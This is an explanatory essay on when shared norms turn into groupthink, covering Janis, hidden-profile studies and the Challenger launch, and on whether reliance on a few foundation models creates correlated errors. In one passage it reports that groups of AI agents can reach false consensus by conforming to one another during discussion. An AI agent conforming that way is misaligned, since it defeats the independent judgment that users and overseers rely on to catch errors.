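# When shared organizational norms become groupthink, and whether AI monoculture replicates it

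## What are groupthink and AI monoculture?

Groupthink is a failure of group decision-making in which members' desire to agree overrides their appraisal of the alternatives. AI monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same AI model or similar ones. Either can lead many people to make the same mistake at the same time, but for different reasons.

Suppose a committee of ten at an importing company meets to decide whether a new customs rule covers the company's goods. The chair thinks it doesn't. Three members have read the rule and suspect that it does, but each sees nobody object and stays quiet. The company ships without a permit and pays a fine. Now suppose ten importers in ten cities, with no contact between them, each ask the same AI model whether the rule covers their goods. All ten get the same wrong answer, ship without a permit and pay a fine, though nobody at any of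 the firms held back a doubt.

### What norms do, and how they go wrong

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about how members should act or judge. Organizations need norms. A nurse can start a shift among strangers because everyone on the ward labels syringes the same way. An air crew that runs its checklist in the same order on every flight saves time and can spot a skipped step more easily. Cohesion also helps organizations. The textbook chapter *Groupthink* notes that people in cohesive groups enjoy their membership more, leave less often and work harder for the group's goals.

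Agreement is no fault in itself either. Competent judges ought to agree fairly often, because they are all responding to the same facts. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, put this in terms of two jurors. If the first juror is any good at the job, a "guilty" opinion from that juror makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so more likely that the second juror thinks so too:

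Pr(juror 2 thinks guilty | juror 1 thinks guilty) > Pr(juror 2 thinks guilty)

It would be worrying if jurors' opinions were unrelated to one another, so a unanimous vote alone is poor evidence that a group has stopped thinking. Judging whether it has requires knowing how the members came to agree and whether they would have noticed if they were wrong.

Researchers have described several ways organizations lose that ability. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word for how people think when members of a close-knit group seek agreement so strongly that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Members soften their criticism of their leaders' and colleagues' ideas, even in their private thoughts.

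The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how people gradually come to accept signals that they would have considered unsafe under earlier standards. Each time a departure from the standards ends without an accident, it becomes part of what people consider normal, and they judge the next departure against that.

Institutional rigidity is an organization's failure to change its rules and routines after the conditions that justified them have changed. Members may see the mismatch and still find that budgets, training and careers depend on the old rules and routines.

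Groupthink can develop in a single afternoon. Normalization of deviance usually takes months or years in which nothing goes wrong, and a rigid routine can continue after everyone who chose it has left.

### Foundation models and AI monoculture

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many people then adapt to their own uses. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers pre-train them. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, a web of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

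Next, post-training shapes how the model answers. The developer may train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. Through post-training, a developer's choices about tone, caution and what counts as a helpful answer reach everyone who uses the model.

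Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. An importer with a customs question won't pay that, and neither will a hospital or a mid-sized bank, so they rent. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes monoculture partly to how few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. Software vendors can also rent, building their products on another company's model. Ten importers could therefore buy ten different compliance assistants that all run on the same model.

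Of 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies working alone produced 87, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Business customers are also concentrated among a few suppliers. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) used records from Ramp, a company whose data cover business spending in the United States. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI product. Anthropic was paid by 44.8%, OpenAI by 40.6% and SpaceXAI, in third place, by 6.3%. Given the overlap between the top two shares, at least 28.6% of businesses, about half of those that paid for any AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that these figures leave out free tools such as Google's Gemini and AI features inside other software,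 so a firm can depend on a foundation model without its accounts showing it.

The market for frontier models may well be less concentrated than people assume. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Usage of frontier models scored about 1,150, roughly what nine equal suppliers would produce and well under the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Akimitsu finds the severe concentration further up the supply chain, in chip packaging and in the machines that print chips. Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. This kind of concentration limits who can build a new leading model, but it doesn't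 by itself make existing models give similar answers.

Nine suppliers offer nine different opinions only if their models differ in the ways that matter, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three: developers all train on large portions of the public internet, post-train toward similar ideas of helpfulness, and nearly all use the same basic network design, the transformer. Developers also use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation makes capable models cheaper, which increases the number of suppliers, but the new models resemble existing ones.

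Monoculture therefore needs a broad definition. Much of the research calls it algorithmic monoculture, a term Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* extends the term to similar models and similar datasets. In a polyculture, decision-makers use different models or methods. Both words come from farming, where a farmer who plants only one crop loses everything to a disease that kills it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reasonably warn against relying on that analogy to judge algorithmic monoculture. People want algorithms partly for their consistency, since an algorithm treats like cases alike and human judges often don't.

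### Two ways to agree

The committee illustrates agreement through social influence, in which people respond to one another. The ten importers illustrate agreement through a common cause, in which separate judges draw on the same source without influencing one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that judges who never talk to each other may still not be independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but the voters may have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been bad, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The common cause may even be unrelated to the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who think better of a defendant on sunny days. Even if each juror deliberated alone, a sunny day would sway them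 all in the same direction.

Groupthink leaves evidence of doubt inside the group. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum strongly objecting to the plan but, as Janis recounts, kept quiet about his objections in the meetings. Members may not feel much pressure to agree. Janis thought that people absorb a group's norms until they suppress their own criticism without intending to, so a meeting can be friendly even when groupthink is strong. Historians can still find Schlesinger's doubts in his memorandum.

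Each compliance officer at the ten importers asked a sensible question, read a fluent answer and acted on it. An auditor who interviewed everyone at one of the firms would find no overbearing chair and no silenced colleague, and might well approve of the procedure. The pattern appears only when someone compares the ten decisions, and no single firm is in a position to do that. Asking around can make things worse, because an officer who calls a friend at another importer and hears the same answer will probably take it as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same source.

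A useful test is whether the judges respond to one another. The importers don't, so their agreement has a common cause, even if the model is also a kind of influence. It could be called one because ten firms that obey one model look much like a crowd that blindly follows one opinion leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention such a crowd, whose majority is no wiser than the leader.

Many real cases will mix groupthink and monoculture. Suppose the ten committee members had each consulted the same model the night before. They would arrive already in agreement, then take one another's agreement as support for their view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Agents may reach a false consensus because they share a base model, training history or set of instructions, or because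 they conform to one another during discussion.

### Similar outputs, correlated errors and harm

Discussions of monoculture often run together three things that can occur separately.

Researchers call growing similarity among texts, ideas or answers output homogenization. Similarity can be appropriate. Ten firms that ask for the current sales tax rate in Ohio should all get the same number. But if the ten firms ask for an advertising slogan and get near-copies, the group has lost collective diversity (the degree to which its members' contributions differ), even though no slogan is false.

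Errors are correlated when judges get the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose each of ten importers gets one customs question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, any two will both be wrong on one question in a hundred, and all ten will be wrong on one in ten billion. If all ten instead copy a model that errs at the same rate, they will all be wrong on one question in ten, even though each firm is as accurate as before. Errors can be correlated even when the outputs differ. For example, two models might both misdate the same obscure treaty but give different years.

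Judging whether models agree "more often than independent judges would produce" requires a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement independent judges would show. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the analyst has to choose one. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, the simplest null model predicts that both will be wrong on 4%. But if half the questions are so easy that nobody misses them, and each judge misses 40% of the hard half, then independent judges will both be wrong on 8%. An analyst who ignores difficulty would see twice the expected overlap and call it monoculture. The result also depends on which models and questions the analyst compares.

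Monoculture is harmful only if someone ends up worse off because of it. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring example, 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, so ten people go without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use ninety. A shared ranking changes who the ten are, and the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice of the next. But if every decision-maker accepts anyone above a fixed score, as a lender might, the same applicant can fail everywhere. This pattern, in which the same person receives the same result from many decision-makers, is called outcome homogenization. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) illustrates it with voice assistants. If every product on the market uses one algorithm that can't recognize how a particular person speaks, that person has no product to switch to.

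A shared model can also cause harm without giving a wrong answer. Kathleen Creel and colleagues, in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), compare a foundation model to a part used in many makes of car or airplane, and they list service failure among the faults that could spread from it. If the ten importers all run their paperwork through one supplier, they all stop when its service goes down.

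Whether AI monoculture replicates groupthink depends on a series of questions, and the comparison could fail at any of them. The first two are about people. When does a group stop questioning its own decisions, and how does an organization come to accept a risk it once ruled out? Can decision-makers end up worse off as a group if they all switch to a better model? Do different companies' models make the same mistakes, and do they give the same answers to questions with no right answer? If so, do the people who use them also converge, and does working together make AI agents conform further? Have shared systems failed together in real use? If people and systems do converge, can they still detect their mistakes, and what would keep enough judgments independent to make that possible?

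## When does a group stop questioning its own decisions?

Irving Janis argued that a group stops questioning its decisions when it is cohesive, its procedures are weak and the decision puts its members under stress. He first published the idea in 1971 and developed it into a causal model over the next decade. Some parts of that model have done much better in tests than others, and cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, has done badly.

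### Janis's causal model

In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) describe Janis's groupthink model step by step before criticizing it. The model starts with cohesion, which is roughly how much members value belonging to the group. Janis held that groupthink requires at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone doesn't produce it.

Janis listed four structural faults that make groupthink more likely: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader promotes a favorite option, it has no set procedure for weighing options, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. A group with no set procedure lacks a norm, so in Janis's model a group can fall into groupthink by having too few norms as well as by enforcing the wrong ones.

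Stress also contributes, when members face a serious outside threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. They may also have lost confidence in themselves because they recently failed at something, find the problem too hard, or see no morally acceptable choice.

Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Janis thought this was a way of coping with a frightening choice. A person facing one may stop looking for alternatives, misread warnings and forget awkward facts, and this is easier in a close group where everyone agrees.

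Janis named eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement, and pressure anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", Janis's word for members who keep unwelcome information from the group.

The symptoms lead to defects in the decision. The group considers too few options and too few of its objectives. It doesn't re-examine the risks of its preferred option or the merits of the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, gives more weight to whatever supports its choice, and makes no plan in case that choice fails.

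Janis wrote in 1989 that two or three symptoms in a group's minutes weren't enough to diagnose groupthink. An investigator had to find practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions that came before them and the defects in decision-making that followed.

### The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and a circle of close advisers had approved the plan after weeks of meetings. In Janis's account, they believed that if the landing failed the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains, although any map would have shown some 80 miles of swamp and jungle in the way. Janis's example of a mindguard is Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, who took Arthur Schlesinger aside at a party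 and said that the president had made up his mind and Schlesinger shouldn't push any further.

Eighteen months later, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy called together many of the same people. They were still a close group, and the threat was far worse, but Kennedy had changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that advisers would speak freely, split them into subgroups, brought in outside experts and had two members challenge whatever the others proposed. After considering an air strike, the group settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis concluded that a cohesive group under great stress can avoid groupthink if its procedures are good.

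Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compared these two decisions with Kennedy's handling of Vietnam and found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. That isn't strong support for Janis's theory, since a poor process is part of what he meant by groupthink.

The contrast is also less clear-cut than Janis made it seem. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a 1989 reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. Kennedy's advisers agreed very quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, and only then thought carefully about which one. McCauley classed the quick decision as groupthink. He also scored each case for eight conditions adapted from Janis. The Bay of Pigs decision and the careful choice of a blockade each had five, so the number of conditions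 can't explain why only the first went wrong.

In 1998 Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis never had, and found that much of this evidence didn't fit Janis's description. Kramer suggested that the desire to keep political power can produce what looks like groupthink in governments (recounted in Turner and Pratkanis, 1998, *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*). A president who dismisses doubts about an invasion may be more worried about looking weak to voters than about harmony among the advisers, and the minutes of the meeting could look the same in either case.

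*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another reading, in which Kennedy's and Nixon's advisers both had a "runaway norm". In this account, members of a group that prizes toughness, for example, try to outdo one another in showing it, so the norm grows more extreme without anyone deciding that it should. This is an appealing explanation of how a useful norm could become harmful, but it depends on two cases that researchers had already searched for signs of groupthink.

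### Testing the model

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the most ambitious test on historical cases, covering ten decisions. Seven came from Janis's own case studies: five failures (Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam and the Watergate cover-up) and two successes (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). Janis had suggested the other three as likely examples of groupthink without studying them closely.

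The researchers analyzed books and articles about each decision using a method called a Q-sort. A rater takes a fixed set of statements about group behavior and sorts them by how well each one fits the author's account. The researchers then compared the resulting pattern with those expected for a perfect case of groupthink, for careful groups, and for groups that go wrong in other ways.

All seven of Janis's classifications held up. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched groupthink. Groupthink did not fit President Ford's 1975 operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, or President Carter's 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. The Iran mission was a disaster anyway. A group can think carefully and still fail, so a bad outcome isn't proof of groupthink.

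Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. They found strong links from structural faults to the drive for agreement, from that drive to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesion and stress were weak, and they proposed a simpler model without either.

Ten cases are very few for estimating a chain of causes. The people who wrote the books also already knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite experiments in which people who learned of a bad outcome inferred that the process must have been bad too. This tendency could make the groups that failed seem more affected by groupthink than they were. The Iran case is somewhat reassuring, because the raters found a careful process there despite the outcome.

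Aldag and Fuller's larger complaint is that researchers mostly studied fiascoes. Someone who examines only failures can't tell what causes them, because the same features may be just as common in groups that succeed. Members of many good committees feel sure they are right and want consensus. Aldag and Fuller found that no study had tested the full model or produced results that all agreed with it. An earlier critique, quoted in a McGraw Hill textbook, called the theory "a grab-bag of phenomena".

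The complaint about fiascoes applies only partly to a 1987 study by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth, which covered 19 international crises with a range of outcomes. More defects in the decision process were associated with worse results for American interests and a greater increase in international conflict. This supports the last step in the theory, from a poor process to a poor result, but it doesn't show that a desire for agreement caused the poor process.

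Laboratory experiments could in principle settle that, but there haven't been many. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of any kind in 25 years, although the term had entered the dictionary within three years of Janis's book. Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause. More often the conditions changed how people talked without clearly changing how well they decided. Turner and Pratkanis suspect that scholars accepted groupthink through the kind of uncritical agreement Janis had warned about.

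### Why cohesion fares badly

Cohesion was high in all eight of the historical decisions McCauley examined, including the two good ones, so it can't explain why some were good and others bad. Experimenters can vary cohesion, but when Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994, they found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions.

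Weak experiments may partly explain why the results didn't match Janis's predictions. In a 1978 study, John Courtright made groups "cohesive" by telling some first-year students that they were likely to be compatible, which is a much weaker bond than that among people who have run a presidential campaign together. But weakness alone should have produced fainter versions of the effects Janis predicted, and Esser's review includes three studies, from 1985, 1986 and 1992, in which members of cohesive groups censored themselves *less*. This may be because it is easier to argue with a friend than with a stranger when you expect the friendship to survive the argument.

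What holds the group together also matters. Mullen and colleagues found tentative evidence that cohesion harms decisions when it comes from personal liking and the group is large, but not when it comes from commitment to the task. Bertram Raven's 1974 study of Watergate found that Nixon's men weren't especially fond of one another, but they were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to stay in the group. Paul 't Hart thought something similar happened in the Iran–Contra affair, when officials who secretly sold arms to Iran complied in advance with what they assumed President Reagan wanted. Janis may have been right that attachment can silence people, but wrong to judge attachment by how well they got along.

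In 2005, the social psychologist Robert Baron argued that self-censorship, false impressions of consensus and contempt for outsiders occur in many ordinary groups, even without a crisis or an overbearing leader. Baron proposed conditions that are much easier to meet: members identify with the group, the group has a noticeable norm or leaning, and members doubt their own ability to judge the question. If Baron is right, experiments that compared cohesive groups with less cohesive ones found little difference partly because both had the symptoms. But a theory this broad has trouble explaining why some groups don't develop them.

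### Missing the better option without any pressure

Hidden-profile experiments show that ordinary groups can easily make bad decisions. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985 by asking students to choose among candidates for student president. The experimenter divides the facts among the members so that together they show which option is best, but each member's share favors a worse one.

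*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is clearly better. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the other judges don't know.

| | A's strengths | A's weaknesses | B's strengths | B's weaknesses |
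|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts all three judges share | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra facts each judge holds alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| What each judge can see | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every judge walks in preferring B. Discussion ought to fix this, but chance works against it. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that the judge knows. A fact that only one judge holds has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all three hold has three chances:

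1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66

The six shared facts all favor B, and on average about 3.9 of them will come up. The twelve unshared facts all favor A, and about 3.6 of them will come up. So the judges hear slightly more in favor of the worse candidate, although twice as many facts favor the better one. This can happen even when nobody is afraid to speak. Adding members can make it worse, because more people can then mention each shared fact, while still only one person can mention each unshared fact.

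In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report the correlations in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The extent to which a group pooled its unshared facts had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, accounting for about 31% of the variation. The share of the discussion that went to unshared facts had a correlation of only 0.25, accounting for about 6%. Bringing out each fact seems to matter more than dwelling on it. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and also found that teams that shared more information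 performed better.

The eightfold gap doesn't measure how often real committees fail, because experimenters design these tasks so that the shared facts mislead. In most offices, the facts everybody knows probably favor the right choice more often than not.

Sharing all the facts isn't always enough, either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each person some of the facts, then a written discussion that contained all of them. People who started with the wrong preference still hardly ever found the right answer, even with no group pressuring them. They gave more weight to facts that fit their initial choice. Other researchers have estimated that this habit alone would keep almost half of all groups from finding the right answer, even if they exchanged everything they knew.

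A group can also make a decision that none of its members wants. In 1974 the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family that drove for hours through the Texas heat to eat a bad dinner in Abilene, then found out that none of them had wanted to go. Each had agreed because the others seemed keen. Harvey called this the Abilene paradox. A secret ballot would have kept the family at home, but the three judges in the hiring example would still vote for B in one, because they sincerely believe B is better. Janis thought that groupthink mostly involves sincere belief of this kind, although McCauley found signs that some advisers publicly went along with decisions on both the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam while privately disagreeing. Asking people privately what they think is a good way to find silenced doubts, but it won't reveal a fact whose importance nobody has noticed.

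### The conditions that turn a shared norm into groupthink

A shared norm becomes groupthink when members start to treat supporting a particular option as part of belonging to the group, and the group's procedures don't require them to look for facts against that option. The evidence is much stronger for some of the conditions that cause this than for others.

The cause with the most consistent evidence is a leader who pushes a favorite option. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to hold back, then gave their teams a personnel problem at a school. Teams whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and brought up more facts. In 1985, Carrie Leana had student teams decide whom to lay off. Teams with directive leaders discussed fewer options and tended to accept the leader's choice, while privately agreeing with it less. Aldag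 and Fuller object that this is nearly true by definition, since a leader who shuts down discussion will get less of it. The objection is fair for the number of proposals but less convincing for the facts, because members of Flowers's teams held information that their colleagues lacked, and a leader can argue for a plan without stopping anyone from mentioning what they know.

Early statements of preference harm group decisions even when they don't come from the leader. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when members exchanged facts before saying which candidate they preferred, compared with 7% when members stated their preferences first. In a version without live discussion, 61% of people who didn't know the others' preferences found the answer, compared with 28% of those who knew them.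 Knowing the others' preferences lowered the success rate even when one of the other members favored the right candidate.

There is decent but incomplete evidence that the lack of a methodical procedure contributes to groupthink. Tetlock and colleagues found that structural faults had a strong effect, but they combined the faults into one measure, so their result can't show which ones matter. In Courtright's laboratory study, cohesive groups disagreed least when told that time was short and cooperation necessary. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found in 1993 that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. However, one study found that procedure had no effect on the quality of decisions. The jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms. The researchers who studied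 the jury credited its methodical way of working, though the absence of a domineering leader may also have helped.

Whether a group can share a norm without losing its judgment also depends on what the norm is. Tom Postmes and colleagues gave some groups a norm of reaching consensus and others a norm of thinking critically, then set them a hidden-profile task. The critical groups did better. Both kinds of group shared a norm, so sharing one can't explain why the consensus groups did worse. This is a single experiment, but the researchers set the norms themselves instead of inferring them afterwards from a fiasco.

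The evidence linking isolation and similarity among members to groupthink comes mainly from historical cases. McCauley found that these two conditions and a leader who promotes a favorite option were the best predictors of groupthink. Only one laboratory study in Esser's review tested isolation. Isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. The better evidence on similarity concerns members' opinions rather than their backgrounds. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that those whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate.

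The evidence that stress causes groupthink is weak, even though Janis built the theory around it. Tetlock and colleagues found little effect in the historical cases, and most experimenters who tried to create a threat found no effect. Marlene Turner and colleagues had more success in 1992, when they told groups that a video of any poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under this threat decided badly, much as Janis would have expected, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a further experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse ready in case they did poorly.

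## How does an organization come to accept a risk it once ruled out?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA had kept flying with a known fault. Over more than four years of flights, NASA's engineers and managers had come to accept the kind of damage that destroyed *Challenger*.

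### How burned seals became normal

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded both from the flame. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to reach the rings at all.

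In a 1977 test, Thiokol engineers found that pressure made the joint open slightly, although they had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design, and one of their memos warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening mattered much. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

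In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, so the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules called for a backup in a part this critical, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983 and the shuttle kept flying.

After a flight in February 1984 came back with damaged rings in two joints, which the designers had never expected, Thiokol's engineers set a limit on how much damage was tolerable. They calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at well above the pressure in the motor. The margin was only about 5%, but Marshall's staff accepted the limit and recorded that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

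Each safe return seemed to confirm the limit, even as damage became more common. Before launch, technicians tested the joints by pumping air between the rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. Engineers knew about the holes, but they wanted a higher test pressure to be sure that the rings themselves were sealing. NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Over the same period, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle attached to the booster, rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

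In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas blew past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have the same problem, but they called the condition acceptable. By the time their 18-page analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it had been cut to one page that didn't mention temperature.

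Three months later, the first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Only the backup ring, which had also started to erode, held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag on a serious problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy said that the putty had hidden a bad ring during a low-pressure air test, and that testing at 200 pounds would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked why managers still trusted the same kind of calculation for the joints between segments. By the night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers were relying on a higher limit, based on tests in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut away.

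### The night before the launch

On a conference call with NASA on the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of engineering, said he was appalled, but also that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

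During the break, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. When NASA's shuttle project manager at Marshall asked everyone on the line for objections, nobody spoke.

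Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night the engineers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Years of accepted damage help explain the switch, because flying with some erosion had become normal and the proposal to stop now seemed to need proof.

Better evidence was within reach. The participants looked only at flights with damaged joints, which had launched at anything from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. Rings in the joints between segments had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is the number of ways to pick four flights from those seven, divided by the number of ways to pick four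 from all 24:

35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300.

### Why Vaughan says people followed the rules

Vaughan originally chose *Challenger* as a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study and discovered, in the project's 13th month, that the people involved had complied with NASA's rules.

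Several commissioners thought that waiving a launch constraint amounted to ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document showing that an issue had received an extra review and managers had approved an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster paperwork, and said that flying with erosion was like playing Russian roulette. But Vaughan found the same words in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. A procedure written before the first launch required engineers to decide whether the risks they couldn't remove were acceptable. In Vaughan's view nobody was gambling, because an analysis and a run of safe flights had convinced the engineers that the joint was safe.

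Vaughan found the same five steps in launch after launch. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and flew again. The damage they accepted in one round became the standard for the next.

The warnings looked less alarming one at a time than they do listed together. When engineers made a fix and several undamaged flights followed, they thought they had solved the problem. Later, damage was so common that it seemed routine. Engineers also expected to trade off cost, schedule and safety, because their profession had trained them to. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and was expensive to replace. Senior officials might have stepped in, but they relied on condensed summaries from the people who had already accepted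 the risk. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy".

In normalization of deviance, people follow a procedure that gradually expands what counts as an acceptable risk. Tougher penalties might deter people who knowingly break rules, but they would do little to change people who sincerely believe they are complying.

Vaughan's argument has gaps. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, is mostly persuaded but objects that "they followed the rules" assumes what needs proof, since people can also use rules as cover. Meiksins adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than they appeared. Marshall's managers also broke at least one rule. NASA required them to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Presidential Commission found that managers at that level apparently didn't know about this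 constraint. Boisjoly had a different objection, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

### Was it groupthink?

Groupthink was the dominant explanation of the accident until Vaughan's book came out in 1996, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck made the case for it in 1991 by analyzing the launch decision with Janis's model. They added two conditions to the model, time pressure and leadership style, that affect whether a group develops symptoms of groupthink.

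Plenty of the testimony supports this reading. Hardy's reaction put pressure on the engineers, and everyone took the silence at the end for agreement. Marshall's director heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was settled. The two officials above the project managers in the launch chain heard nothing about the argument. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference, which surprised the Presidential Commission.

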